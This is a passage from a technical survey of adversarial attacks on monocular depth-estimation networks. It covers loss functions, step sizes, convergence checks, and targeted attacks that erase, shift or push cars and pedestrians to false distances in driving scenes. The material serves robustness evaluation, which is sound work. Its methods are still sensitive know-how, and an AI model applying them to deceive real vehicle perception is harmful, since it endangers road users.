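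True depth is hard to obtain. Laser scans cover only part of a KITTI image, and a pixel without a reference depth contributes nothing to the loss or the score. Its predicted depth may still change, because neighbouring depths tend to move together, but the score will not include that change. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) point out in *CosPGD* that many benchmark datasets do not provide the ground truth for their test images.

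The model's own prediction for the unaltered image can serve as the reference, since it is always available and covers every pixel. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) used this kind of reference for networks that predict a steering angle. Machiraju and Balasubramanian trained an image generator to add fog that would move the predicted angle at least a chosen amount from its clear-weather value, and the average deviation was nearly one radian.

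When the reference is the model's own prediction on the clean image, the loss measures change instead of error. Suppose a model places a car at 13 m when its true depth is 10 m. An attack that moves the prediction to 10 m corrects it, but the loss records a change of 3 m. Researchers can optimise this loss and still report the error against true depth wherever measurements exist.

If the loss measures error against the model's prediction on the unaltered image, an L2 attack with a small additive perturbation cannot move away when starting from that image, because the gradient there is zero. Balda and colleagues encountered the same problem. L1 does not help, because it has a corner at zero error, where common software returns a gradient of zero. RMSE is worse, because its gradient at that point is zero divided by zero.

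The usual remedy, a random start, is

x₀ = Clip{x + u},

where each entry of u comes from a uniform distribution between −ε and ε. Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *DispBench*, a robustness benchmark for stereo networks, use different names for the two versions: BIM starts from the clean image and PGD from a random point. A clean start still works when the reference is measured depth, because the model always has some error to enlarge.

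The random noise may move a depth by only a few millimetres, but that is enough for a sign step to work, because its length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Plain gradient descent on L2 would begin very slowly. The noise also affects the direction of the attack. If it moves a surface slightly farther away, the loss grows as the attack moves that surface even farther, so a different random start can lead to a different depth map. An attacker can run several starts and keep the one with the largest loss.

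### Why a loss from segmentation overshoots

A targeted attack, by contrast, starts with a nonzero gradient because the target differs from the current prediction. The risk is that the prediction moves past the target.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced an attack called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). A segmentation network gives each pixel a score for every class, such as road or person, and picks the class with the highest score. DAG chooses a wrong class for each pixel and minimises

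Σ (score of the correct class − score of the chosen wrong class).

DAG's loss pushes the network away from its old output and towards a new one at the same time. Once a pixel has a wrong label, the loss ignores it. On one network, DAG reduced the mean overlap between predicted and true regions from 65.5 to 4.1 percent. The same perturbations with their values shuffled had almost no effect.

Wong and colleagues explain why this design suits segmentation but not depth. Class probabilities sum to one, so lowering the old class's probability raises the others. DAG uses raw scores, which have no fixed sum, but its rule for dropping pixels also limits the push. Depth has neither safeguard, so a loss that pushes the prediction away from its old value keeps pushing after it reaches the target.

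A single pixel shows the problem. Let its old predicted depth be 10 m and its target 11 m. A DAG-like loss is the squared distance to the target minus the squared distance to the old value:

(p − 11)² − (p − 10)² = 21 − 2p.

This expression has no minimum because it keeps falling as p grows, so the attack pushes the surface to 12 m, 20 m or as far as the budget allows. With absolute distances, the loss falls until p reaches 11 m and is flat beyond that, so it gives no gradient to correct an overshoot.

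Giving the push away from the old value a smaller weight w, between 0 and 1, creates a minimum in the wrong place. If d₀ is the old depth and dᵗ the target, the minimum of the squared version is at

p = dᵗ + [w/(1 − w)] · (dᵗ − d₀).

For w = 0.5, that is 12 m instead of 11 m.

Wong and colleagues removed the push away from the old value and kept only a normalised L1 distance to the target, which at each pixel is

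|pᵢ − dᵢᵗ| / dᵢᵗ.

The absolute relative error has a slope of −1/dᵢᵗ when the predicted depth is below the target dᵢᵗ and +1/dᵢᵗ when it is above, so the gradient changes direction if the prediction overshoots. But the slope stays the same size right up to the target, so large steps can make the prediction jump back and forth across it. Dividing by the target depth gives a 10 percent miss the same weight at every distance.

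They compared this loss with a version of DAG adapted to depth, using each to make the whole scene appear 5 or 10 percent closer or farther. DAG consistently ended farther from the target, and its results generally varied more. Their error measure had the same formula as their loss, which favours that loss just as RMSE favours L2. Still, the one-pixel calculation gives an independent reason to expect the same outcome.

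Some attackers need only a minimum change, such as a car that appears at least 20 m farther away. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, used a hinge loss for this purpose. They attacked models that estimate a person's drowsiness or reaction time from electrical signals of the brain. With h for the model, x′ for the altered input and t for the required change, the attacker minimises

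max{h(x) + t − h(x′), 0}.

The loss becomes zero once the output has risen by the target amount t, so the attack stops raising it. With t = 0.2, nearly all the attacks succeeded, while random noise of similar size never did. Repeated sign steps still overshot the target slightly, raising the average output of one drowsiness model by 0.245. A slower method that also minimised the size of the perturbation raised it by 0.200.

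The steering-angle loss of Machiraju and Balasubramanian also includes a minimum deviation, but they subtract the actual deviation from it without cutting the result off at zero. The minimum is therefore a constant that does not affect the gradient, and the attack keeps trying to increase the deviation after reaching it. A hinge at each depth pixel would instead remove a pixel from the loss once its predicted depth had changed enough, much as in DAG, and leave more of the perturbation budget for the others.

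### Spreading the attack across the image

All the untargeted losses above add up errors over the image, so an attack can raise the total by making a few bad pixels even worse. The CosPGD attack of Agnihotri and colleagues tries to prevent this by giving each pixel's loss a weight. In the untargeted version, the attacker maximises

Σ cos(ψ(fᵢ), yᵢ′) · ℓᵢ,

where fᵢ is the list of output values at pixel i and ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss there. The softmax function ψ turns the outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, and yᵢ′ is the reference in a comparable form. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Pixels that are still correct therefore get the most weight. The targeted version minimises Σ (1 − cos(ψ(fᵢ), yᵢ′)) · ℓᵢ, so pixels far from the target get the most weight.

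After 40 iterations, PGD had reduced a segmentation network's mean overlap to 6.79 percent, and CosPGD had reduced it to 0.08 percent. Agnihotri and colleagues also attacked optical flow, the motion of each pixel between two video frames, with zero motion as the target. The two attacks were equally far from the target after three iterations, but after 40 the average distance was 7.3 pixels for PGD and 4.8 for CosPGD.

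CosPGD's advantage over PGD largely disappeared in untargeted attacks on optical flow. Both attacks caused about the same average error, even though PGD made large changes at a few pixels and CosPGD made moderate changes at many. For a depth map, the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 would show this difference better than the RMSE, which gives extra weight to very large errors.

Neither the CosPGD paper nor the stereo benchmark by Agnihotri and colleagues tests the attack on monocular depth. The benchmark comes closest, because it includes CosPGD among its attacks on networks that predict disparity from two images.

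CosPGD's cosine weighting also fails for most depth estimators because they output one number per pixel. The softmax of a single number z is e^z/e^z = 1, whatever z is. The reference becomes 1 too, so the cosine is always 1. Applied literally, untargeted CosPGD is therefore ordinary PGD, while targeted CosPGD multiplies every loss by 1 − 1 = 0 and has no gradient.

Some depth networks, such as AdaBins, first output a probability for each of several distance ranges. The cosine similarity between two sets of these probabilities can vary, but it ignores the order of the ranges. If an attack moves nearly all the probability into one wrong range, the similarity is close to zero whether that range is next to the correct one or 50 m away.

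A depth attack needs a weight that depends on the size of the error. The l_depth term in Hu and Okatani's combined loss already has one, since its slope, 1/(n(eᵢ + 0.5)), shrinks as the error eᵢ grows. Recent work on weighting, such as *TsallisPGD* (2026), has focused on segmentation.

### When the evaluation rescales the prediction

The losses so far assume that the prediction and the reference are in the same units. For a model that predicts only relative depth, an evaluator first fits the prediction to the reference with a scale s, and often a shift t as well. This fit can hide the effect of an attack.

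If an attack makes every prediction 10 percent too large, surfaces at 5, 10 and 40 m are predicted at 5.5, 11 and 44 m, and the RMSE is 2.4 m. If the evaluator then rescales the attacked prediction to fit the reference, the scale factor s is 1/1.1, all three depths return to their correct values and the error is zero. Wong and colleagues wanted to study this kind of change, so they used the version of their main test network that was trained on stereo pairs and predicts depth in metres.

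Alignment can also move errors from one pixel to another. Suppose an attack changes 5 m to 5.5 m and 50 m to 45 m, an error of 10 percent at each pixel. The least-squares scale is 1.108, because the far pixel dominates the fit. After rescaling, the far pixel is almost exactly right and the near one is 22 percent too far away.

Alignment removes even more of the error caused by the attack when the evaluator can also fit a shift, as for the inverse depth from Depth Anything V2. For the same three surfaces, the correct inverse depths are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.025 per metre. If an attack halves each value and adds 0.05, they become 0.15, 0.1 and 0.0625, which correspond to 6.7, 10 and 16 m. The attack has moved the building from 40 m to 16 m, but the evaluator can undo the change exactly with s = 2 and t = −0.1.

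### What an attack on relative depth must change

If the evaluator fits only a scale, the attack must change the ratios between depths. If the evaluator also fits a shift, the attack must change the relative spacing of the predicted values. In the last example, the car lies 43 percent of the way from the building to the kerb in inverse depth, both before and after the attack. To affect the score, the attacker has to change that percentage, for instance to 0 by giving the car the same predicted depth as the building.

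For a whole map, let qᵢ be the predicted value at pixel i and gᵢ the reference in the same kind of unit. The squared error after alignment is

L = min over s and t of Σ (s·qᵢ + t − gᵢ)².

By a standard result on linear regression, this equals

L = (1 − ρ²) · Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)²,

where ḡ is the average of the reference and ρ is the correlation between prediction and reference. The sum does not depend on the attack, so the attacker can raise the error only by bringing ρ closer to zero. The formula also exposes a flaw in the measure. If an attack reversed near and far perfectly, ρ would be −1 and the error would be zero. An evaluator can prevent this by allowing only positive values of s.

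The fitted values depend on the prediction, so they also enter the gradient. Write rᵢ = s·qᵢ + t − gᵢ for the error that remains after alignment. The chain rule gives

dL/dqᵢ = 2s·rᵢ + (∂L/∂s)(∂s/∂qᵢ) + (∂L/∂t)(∂t/∂qᵢ).

Since s and t minimise L, both ∂L/∂s and ∂L/∂t are zero, so the gradient with respect to qᵢ is just 2s·rᵢ. The attacker can therefore fit s and t at each step, treat them as constants during backpropagation and still get the exact gradient. Because the fit is least-squares, the errors also satisfy Σ rᵢ = 0 and Σ rᵢqᵢ = 0. To first order, then, adding a constant to the map or rescaling it does not change the loss, so the gradient does not push the prediction in either direction.

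This works only if the attacker refits s and t at every step. If they stay fixed at their clean-image values, the attack can raise its loss by rescaling the scene, but the evaluator's new fit will remove that gain. If the reference is the model's own clean prediction, ρ starts at 1 and the gradient is zero there, so the attack again needs a random start.

The shortcut also fails if the fit and the loss use different criteria. A common alignment for video-trained models sets s to the median reference depth divided by the median predicted depth. With an odd number of pixels, only the pixel whose predicted depth is currently the median affects s, so the whole extra term in the gradient falls on that pixel. Increasing its predicted depth lowers s, which reduces the aligned depth of every other pixel. During the attack, a different pixel can become the median, which makes the gradient jump.

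Eigen and colleagues' scale-invariant error is smoother. With dᵢ = ln pᵢ − ln gᵢ, it is

(1/n) Σ dᵢ² − (1/n²)(Σ dᵢ)²,

the variance of the log errors. Making every depth 10 percent larger adds 0.095 to each dᵢ and leaves the variance unchanged. This loss removes a common scale but not a shift.

Whether a change of scale should count as damage depends on how the device uses the depth map. A robot that recalibrates every frame with a few laser measurements will cancel a uniform 10 percent change, but one that calibrated its camera only once will misjudge every distance by 10 percent. Reporting the error twice covers both cases, once with the scale and shift fitted to the clean image and once with them refitted after the attack.

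## Step size and number of steps

After choosing a loss, an attacker must decide how far to move the pixel values at each step and how many steps to take. With poor settings, the loss stops growing long before the model reaches its worst error within the budget, so the model looks more robust than it is.

### Sign steps and raw-gradient steps

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so the step size sets how far each pixel value moves. With a step of 0.005, every pixel value moves by 0.005 at each iteration, unless clipping limits the move or the gradient for that value is exactly zero. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 does not change the step.

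In plain gradient descent, the attacker instead sets a learning rate, which multiplies the gradient. Wong and colleagues used rates from 0.1 to 10 with budgets from 0.002 to 0.02. These rates would be at least 50 times the budget if used as sign steps, but they are reasonable as learning rates because the gradient at each pixel value is tiny.

Their results give a rough estimate of how small the gradients are. In one attack, they tried to make a whole scene appear 10 percent closer or farther with a budget of 0.002, and the relative distance to the target fell from about 0.10 to about 0.03. No pixel value moved by more than 0.002, so if the loss is roughly linear, the absolute gradients must add up to at least 0.07/0.002 = 35, or an average of about 0.0001 for each of the image's 368,640 values. At the best learning rate for this budget, 0.1, a typical value would move 0.00001 per step. Over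 500 steps in one direction, it would move 0.005, which is 2.5 times the budget.

This estimate assumes a loss that averages over the depth map. If the loss instead summed all 122,880 depths, the gradient would be 122,880 times as large, and the same learning rate would immediately push most values to their limits. A published learning rate is therefore of little use with a different loss or network.

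In the supplement to their paper, Wong and colleagues list the best of seven learning rates for each budget. They searched separately for Monodepth and its successor Monodepth2:

| Budget | Best rate, Monodepth | Best rate, Monodepth2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 5 |

A tenfold increase in the budget raised the best rate fourfold for one network and fiftyfold for the other. The search tested no rates between 0.1 and 1, so the true best rate for Monodepth2 at the smallest budget may be somewhat higher than 0.1.

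The attack on VNL, an indoor network, used a learning rate of 10. VNL divides its input by the dataset's standard deviation, which makes the image and the perturbation about five times larger. An attacker who adds the perturbation after this division has to multiply the budget and any sign step by five. A learning rate has to be multiplied by 25, because the values must move five times as far and the gradient is only a fifth as large.

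### Total reach in published attacks

For sign steps, the step size times the number of steps gives the reach, which is the farthest a pixel value can travel if its gradient never changes sign. An attack that starts from the unaltered image needs a reach at least equal to the budget to use all of it. A pixel value needs a reach of twice the budget to cross from one limit to the other. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a reach of 2.5 times the budget so that the attack can reach the boundary from any starting point.

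| Study | Budget | Step | Number of steps | Total reach | Reach / budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Lao and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 20/255 | 2.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.025 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Belousov and colleagues | 3/255 | 0.24/255 | 50 | 12/255 | 4 |
| Hu and Okatani | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues set their number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, a rule from earlier work on classifiers. For a budget of ε = 16, both are 20, which leaves little room for a pixel value to change direction. A value that moves the wrong way for two steps can still reach the correct limit in the remaining 18, but after three wrong steps it ends at 14 instead of 16. With the settings of Belousov and colleagues, a value can move the wrong way for 18 of the 50 steps and still reach the limit.

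Hu and Okatani used a step of 1 with budgets from 0.05 to 0.2 and did not state their pixel scale. The step and the budget must be on the same scale, with each step larger than the whole budget, because the results differ between budgets. The RMSE after ten steps was 1.465 m with a budget of 0.05 and 1.792 m with a budget of 0.1. A step of 1 usually means one brightness level out of 255, or about 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1, but ten such steps would reach only 0.039, which is below every budget, so all the budgets would give the same result.

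### Steps that are too small or too large

If an attack's steps are too small, it tests a smaller budget than the stated one. Ten steps of 0.0005 change a pixel value by at most 0.005, which leaves at least three quarters of a 0.02 budget unused.

A step that is too large makes the prediction jump back and forth, which matters most in a targeted attack. In the earlier illustrative image, a sign step of 0.02 could shift one depth by 7.4 m. If the surface is at 10 m and the target is 11 m, the first full-budget step moves the prediction to 17.4 m. The gradient then changes sign, every pixel value flips to its other limit, and the prediction falls to 2.6 m. It never settles near 11 m. Each step of 0.0005 changes the depth by about 0.18 m, so the prediction passes 11 m on the sixth step and then stays within 0.2 m of it.

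Large steps harm an untargeted attack less, since its strongest perturbations tend to have most values at a limit anyway. With Hu and Okatani's oversized steps, the RMSE rose by more than half between the first step and the fifth, but five more steps added only 0.014 m. The attack may have stopped improving because the steps were too large, rather than because it had converged. When thousands of values flip at once, the gradient at the old image is a poor guide to the loss at the new one.

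The best step size also depends on the perturbation budget. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a paper on classifiers, reports a separate search for each budget and notes that smaller budgets typically require smaller steps.

### Momentum and automatic step sizes

Momentum damps this back-and-forth movement because successive gradients with opposite signs partly cancel in the running total. But it also delays necessary changes of direction. Zhang and colleagues used a momentum factor of 1 and 20 steps. With these settings, if a pixel value's gradient is positive for the first ten steps and then negative, with the same size throughout, the running total stays positive until the 20th step, when the attack ends, so the value never turns back. With a factor of 0.5, it would turn back within two steps. This delay may be one reason why momentum slightly weakened their untargeted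 attacks on models whose gradients they had. In targeted attacks on the same models, where the goal was to make objects appear 100 m away, momentum helped slightly, raising the average predicted distance by 0.02 to 1.65 m, depending on the model.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used a momentum term that fades faster. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move. The term is part of Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

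APGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After each halving, the attack restarts from the best image it has found. The checkpoints become more frequent towards the end of the run, falling at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. If APGD halves the step at each of the first five, the step is ε/16 after iteration 80. The attack therefore explores the whole range early on and refines the best perturbation later.

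Croce and Hein compared APGD with momentum PGD on four classifiers, using fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. Even after 1,000 iterations, the fixed-step attacks tended to level off at a lower loss than APGD. In a larger test on 43 models with the usual classification loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step attacks on 32. The average gain was small, with APGD leaving the models at 54.00 percent accuracy and the strongest fixed-step setting leaving them at 54.84 percent. APGD lost mainly on models whose defences hid the gradient, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

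APGD is still part of the standard test for classifiers, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes. APGD's step schedule needs only a loss to increase, so it also works with any of the depth losses.

Results comparing PGD and APGD on depth estimation are mixed. Cheng and colleagues perturbed a car in driving scenes and measured how much Monodepth2's depth predictions changed. With a budget of 0.05, the average change was 4.74 m under PGD and 5.56 m under APGD. With a budget of 0.1, PGD was stronger, at 11.68 m against 10.22 m. On a version of the network they had trained to resist attacks, PGD caused a change of 12.74 m and APGD only 4.58 m. One possible reason for APGD's weaker results is that they varied the car's distance, viewing angle and background at random. If these also changed during the attack, the loss would rise and fall by chance, and APGD might halve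 its step too early. It is safer to run both attacks and keep the stronger result for each image.

### How many steps, and what they cost

Wong and colleagues tried 200, 400, 500, 800 and 1,000 steps on driving scenes. The final error hardly differed between 500 steps and the two longer runs, so they chose 500 to save time. Their attack took about 12 seconds per image with 500 steps. At that speed, attacking all 6,852 KITTI validation images that Zhang and colleagues used would take about 23 hours, compared with less than an hour for 20 steps.

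The indoor attack was slower. VNL took about 0.15 seconds per prediction, and the attack ran for 1,000 steps, so the forward passes alone took 150 seconds per image. Wong and colleagues therefore used only the first 20 of the 654 test images. Running each of their four targets at each of four budgets on the full test set would have taken at least 18 days.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a rule of thumb for classifiers that the number of iterations needed is proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 1, strong attacks on two standard datasets generally converge in under 100 or under 1,000 iterations. Several of the depth attacks in the table stopped after 10 or 20 iterations.

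### Weak attacks and apparent robustness

A small error under attack can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) retests a defended classifier whose reported accuracy under attack was 48 percent. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy to 26 percent. Using 50 iterations lowered it to 20 percent, and using 250 lowered it to 10 percent, but further iterations made no difference. Repeating the attack three times per image lowered it to 7 percent, and a different type of attack eventually lowered it to zero.

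Adding steps does not always reveal that an attack is too weak. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an attack with 100 steps reduced a classifier's accuracy only from 57.4 to 57.2 percent. An outside evaluator combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and reduced accuracy to 52.9 percent on a sample of 1,000 images. Restarts can help because a single long run can stay near one local maximum.

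The same doubt applies to the small depth errors that Lao and colleagues found for DINOv2. Their attack could reach the limit of the budget, but it took only ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. Their tests on a stereo network show how much repeated steps can matter. With a budget of 0.002, the average disparity error was 3.01 pixels under FGSM and 6.83 under PGD. With a budget of 0.02, it was 14.83 pixels under FGSM and 161.70 under PGD. Rerunning the DINOv2 attack with 50 or 100 smaller steps would help show whether the small errors are due to the encoder or the attack.

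### Checking that an attack has converged

The checks used for classifiers also work for depth estimators if the loss replaces the success rate. A few dozen images are enough for a first pass.

1. **Plot the loss at every step.** If it is still improving at the end, add steps. If it jumps up and down, halve the step size and keep the total reach at two budgets or more. Save the best perturbation from the whole run, because the last one may be worse.
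2. **Double the number of steps.** *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this test because it is hard to choose a sufficient number in advance. If the final loss changes noticeably, double the number again.
3. **Restart from several random points within the budget.** Keep the strongest result for each image. If the results differ widely, a single run is not reliable, and more restarts will probably find larger errors.
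4. **Increase the budget.** Every perturbation within a small budget is also within a larger one, so the best achievable loss cannot get worse. If it does, the attack is at fault. Check the loss itself, because other error measures can move the other way. When Hu and Okatani doubled the budget from 0.05 to 0.1, the RMSE rose but the absolute relative error fell from 0.419 to 0.373.
5. **For a targeted attack, try a budget of 1 on the scale from 0 to 1.** The attacker can then turn the photograph into any other image. If the target is the model's own depth map for a second photograph, an exact solution exists, namely that photograph. An attack that still ends far from the target has an optimisation problem, and its failures at small budgets are not evidence of robustness.

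## Attacks that aim for a chosen depth map

An attacker who wants a specific wrong prediction needs a complete depth map as a target. Attackers usually make one by editing the model's prediction for the unaltered photograph, d = f(x), so the loss starts at zero wherever they leave that prediction unchanged.

### Building the target map

Most edits can be written as one line of arithmetic. Several need a mask M, a grid with a 1 at every pixel of the chosen object or category and a 0 elsewhere. The mask can come from human labels or a segmentation network. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The table applies each edit to a row of five pixels, where a car at 10 m covers the second and third.

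| Target | Formula | Example row (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean prediction) | d | 18, 10, 10, 24, 30 |
| Whole scene 10 percent farther | (1 + α)·d, with α = 0.1 | 19.8, 11, 11, 26.4, 33 |
| Mirrored scene | d with its columns in reverse order | 30, 24, 10, 10, 18 |
| Another scene | f(x₂), for a second photograph x₂ | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Car 10 percent farther | (1 − M)⊙d + (1 + α)·M⊙d | 18, 11, 11, 24, 30 |
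| Car at 100 m | (1 − M)⊙y + C·M, with C = 100 | 18, 100, 100, 24, 30 |
| Car erased | r = (1 − M)⊙d + M⊙e | 18, 20, 22, 24, 30 |
| Car moved one pixel right | (1 − M′)⊙r + M′⊙d′ | 18, 20, 10, 10, 30 |

Here e is the depth interpolated from the car's outline, and M′ and d′ are the mask and the prediction after the shift. A vertical flip reverses the rows instead of the columns. Wong and colleagues used all of these targets except the fixed distance. They describe moving an object in words, as removing it and creating it elsewhere. The last formula is one way to write that.

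The fixed-distance target comes from Zhang and colleagues. Outside the mask, they used the measured depth y as the target instead of the model's prediction. The loss there starts above zero, so part of the perturbation goes towards correcting the model's ordinary errors.

Erasing an object takes more care, because the attacker has to choose depths for the surface behind it. Wong and colleagues interpolate linearly from the predicted depths on the object's outline. On a flat road, this works well horizontally, because all the pixels in a row have about the same depth, but not vertically. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the road, the road is 10 m away at 105 pixels below the horizon and 30 m away at 35 pixels below. Halfway between, at 70 pixels, it is 15 m away, but linear interpolation gives 20 m. Interpolating disparity instead gives exactly 15 m, because the disparity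 of a flat road changes linearly down the image.

A newer way to build the target map is to use a depth-completion network, which predicts missing depths from the valid ones around them. *BadDepth* (2025) does this for a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants false depth maps in the training data instead of perturbing the image later.

### Scaling the whole scene

Wong and colleagues tested whole-scene targets on 200 KITTI driving scenes, mainly with the stereo-trained version of Monodepth2. They measured error relative to the target, so the baseline is the clean prediction's error before the attack. This is 0.1/0.9, or 11.1 percent, when the target is 10 percent closer, and 0.1/1.1, or 9.1 percent, when it is 10 percent farther.

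With the smallest budget, 0.002, the attack reduced this error by about 70 percent, to about 3 percent. With the largest, 0.02, the error fell below about 0.5 percent. Most of the remaining error was at surfaces around 10 m away.

Wong and colleagues then increased the scaling until the attack fell short:

| Budget | Largest scaling reached, closer or farther | Error against that target |
|---|---|---|
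| 0.002 | about 15 percent | reasonable, by their description |
| 0.005 | about 20 percent | reasonable, by their description |
| 0.01 | 30 percent | below 5 percent |
| 0.02 | 45 percent | below 2 percent |

At 45 percent, the average hides a growing spread between scenes, so the attack no longer reaches the target reliably.

For the two smaller budgets, each further 5 percent of scaling added about 4 percentage points of error, roughly as much as if the prediction had stopped changing. If the predicted depth stays at 1.20 times the original when the target is 1.25 times, the error is 0.05/1.25, or 4 percent.

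The achievable change in predicted depth grows more slowly than the perturbation budget. Raising the budget from 0.002 to 0.005 increases the change from 15 percent to 20 percent, whereas proportional growth would give about 37 percent. Either the network responds less and less as the perturbation grows, or the optimiser uses the larger budgets less effectively.

For large factors, moving the scene farther away generally left less error than bringing it closer. Part of this difference arises because the error is divided by the target depth, which is smaller for the closer scene. If both attacks fall short of a 30 percent change by 3 percent of the original depth, the error is 0.03/1.3, or 2.3 percent, for the farther target and 0.03/0.7, or 4.3 percent, for the closer one. The closer target also requires a larger proportional change. Bringing a scene 45 percent closer divides its depth by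 1.8, while moving it 45 percent farther away multiplies its depth by only 1.45.

### Mirrored and substituted scenes

Unlike a change of scale, a horizontal flip alters the layout of the scene, so the attack has to remove surfaces on one side and create them on the other. Wong and colleagues managed this on driving scenes with a perturbation limit of 0.02, but the perturbation was on average about twice as large as for a 10 percent change of scale. One large white wall disappeared from the predicted depth map with surprisingly little change to the image.

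Attacks that tried to flip the depth map vertically failed. Even at the largest perturbation budget, the error stayed at about 15 percent. In the worst cases, parts of the cars and the road remained in the lower half of the depth map, and even the better attempts contained ripples.

An average relative error of 15 percent can hide a serious failure. A patch of road that stays at 8 m where the target is 80 m has an error of 90 percent. If everything else matched the target, such patches could cover a sixth of the image before the average reached 15 percent. The error for this target is much larger before the attack, for example 1,500 percent where the clean prediction is 80 m and the target is 5 m. So the attack did change most of the map, but it left in place the nearby road and cars, which matter most to a driver.

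The figure is also somewhat uncertain. A NeurIPS reviewer of Wong and colleagues' paper summarised the submitted version as reporting an error of about 50 percent for vertical flips and about 15 percent for horizontal ones. Vertical flips were the hardest target in both versions, so their ranking is more reliable than the exact error.

The ranking reversed indoors, where Wong and colleagues attacked VNL, a network trained on measured depth from NYUv2, and found vertical flips easier than horizontal ones. They give two reasons. Rooms vary more in layout than roads, so the network is less biased toward predicting large depths at the top of the image. Rooms are also less symmetrical from left to right than roads, so a horizontal flip requires a larger change.

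The second reason concerns the target, not the network, and the published errors do not separate the two reasons. Reporting how far the clean prediction is from each target would help, because readers could then calculate what share of that distance the attack covered. The indoor test also used only 20 images and one network.

Wong and colleagues' remaining whole-scene target was the model's prediction for a different driving photograph. In their examples, a car vanished and trees replaced a road sign, walls and vegetation appeared along open streets, and a city street with vehicles became an open road. The perturbations were slightly larger on average than those for horizontal flips. But they showed these results only as pictures, with no error figures. The same reviewer asked how they had selected the target scenes and suggested using neighbouring frames of the same video, which would have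 given a systematic series of targets from easy to hard.

### Changing one category of object

With labels for each pixel, Wong and colleagues could also rescale one category and leave the rest of the scene in place. The results differed widely between categories:

| Category | Error for a 5 percent change | Error for a 10 percent change |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, vegetation | about 0.5 percent | about 1 percent |
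| People, traffic signs | about 3 percent | about 6 percent |

These errors presumably refer to the category's own pixels, since people who cover 1 percent of the image would add only about 0.1 percentage points to a whole-image average even if their depth did not change at all. If so, the attack achieved about 90 percent of the requested change for vehicles and vegetation, but only about 40 percent for people and signs. In the fuller ranking, sky was also among the easiest categories, while buildings and flat ground fell in the middle with vehicles.

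Size and shape may explain much of the difference. A pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 40 tall, treated as a rectangle, has 96 of its 400 pixels on the boundary, or 24 percent. A car 80 pixels wide and 50 tall has 6 percent. At the boundary, the attack has to change the depth of one pixel and preserve the depth of its neighbour, so narrow objects are harder to attack. Comparing large and small objects within one category would test this explanation, but Wong and colleagues did not do this.

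### Removing and moving objects

Given a mask for each separate object, the attack could erase a cyclist, a pedestrian or a vehicle from the predicted scene. In one example, it removed several pedestrians but left one nearby. In a second, it removed a truck and a car on the right of the road but kept the cars in the middle. The results still looked like plausible road scenes, so a simple check for absurd depth maps would probably not catch the attack.

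Most of the perturbation was on the object itself, but some was spread around it. Wong and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on each region separately. When they allowed changes only inside the object's mask, some objects vanished completely, including one cyclist, while others lost only their outer parts. When they allowed changes only outside the mask, parts of the object still disappeared, so the network must use the surroundings to estimate the object's depth.

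The attack could also move an object left or right in the predicted depth map by about 8 percent, or about 50 of the 640 pixels if the percentage refers to the image width. It moved one cyclist left, in front of the camera's car, and a truck right, into the wrong lane, where it looked like oncoming traffic. It moved other vehicles up by about 42 percent, so that they appeared to hang in the air. The perturbation was strongest at the object's old and new positions.

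Wong and colleagues present their removal and movement results only as selected pictures and do not report how often either attack succeeded. The pictures show that such changes are possible on Monodepth2, but not how reliably the attacks produce them.

### Setting an object's distance

Zhang and colleagues report averages for a much more extreme change. They selected cars, pedestrians and riders less than 50 m away in KITTI images, outlined them with a segmentation network, and tried to change their predicted depth to 100 m. The budget was 16, as in their untargeted attacks. The table gives the average predicted depth inside the masks, in metres, when the attacker had full access to the model. I-FGSM is the version of PGD that starts from the unaltered image.

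| Network | Clean | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.76 | 23.51 | 72.33 | 72.35 |
| VGG-16 | 20.57 | 24.63 | 74.82 | 76.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.82 | 25.27 | 78.72 | 79.78 |
| ResNet-101 | 21.34 | 31.14 | 56.35 | 56.65 |

FGSM's single step moved the objects' predicted depth by only 3 to 10 m. The repeated attacks moved it from about 21 m to between 56 and 80 m, 45 to 74 percent of the way to the target. ResNet-101's predictions changed least under the repeated attacks, as they did under the untargeted attacks.

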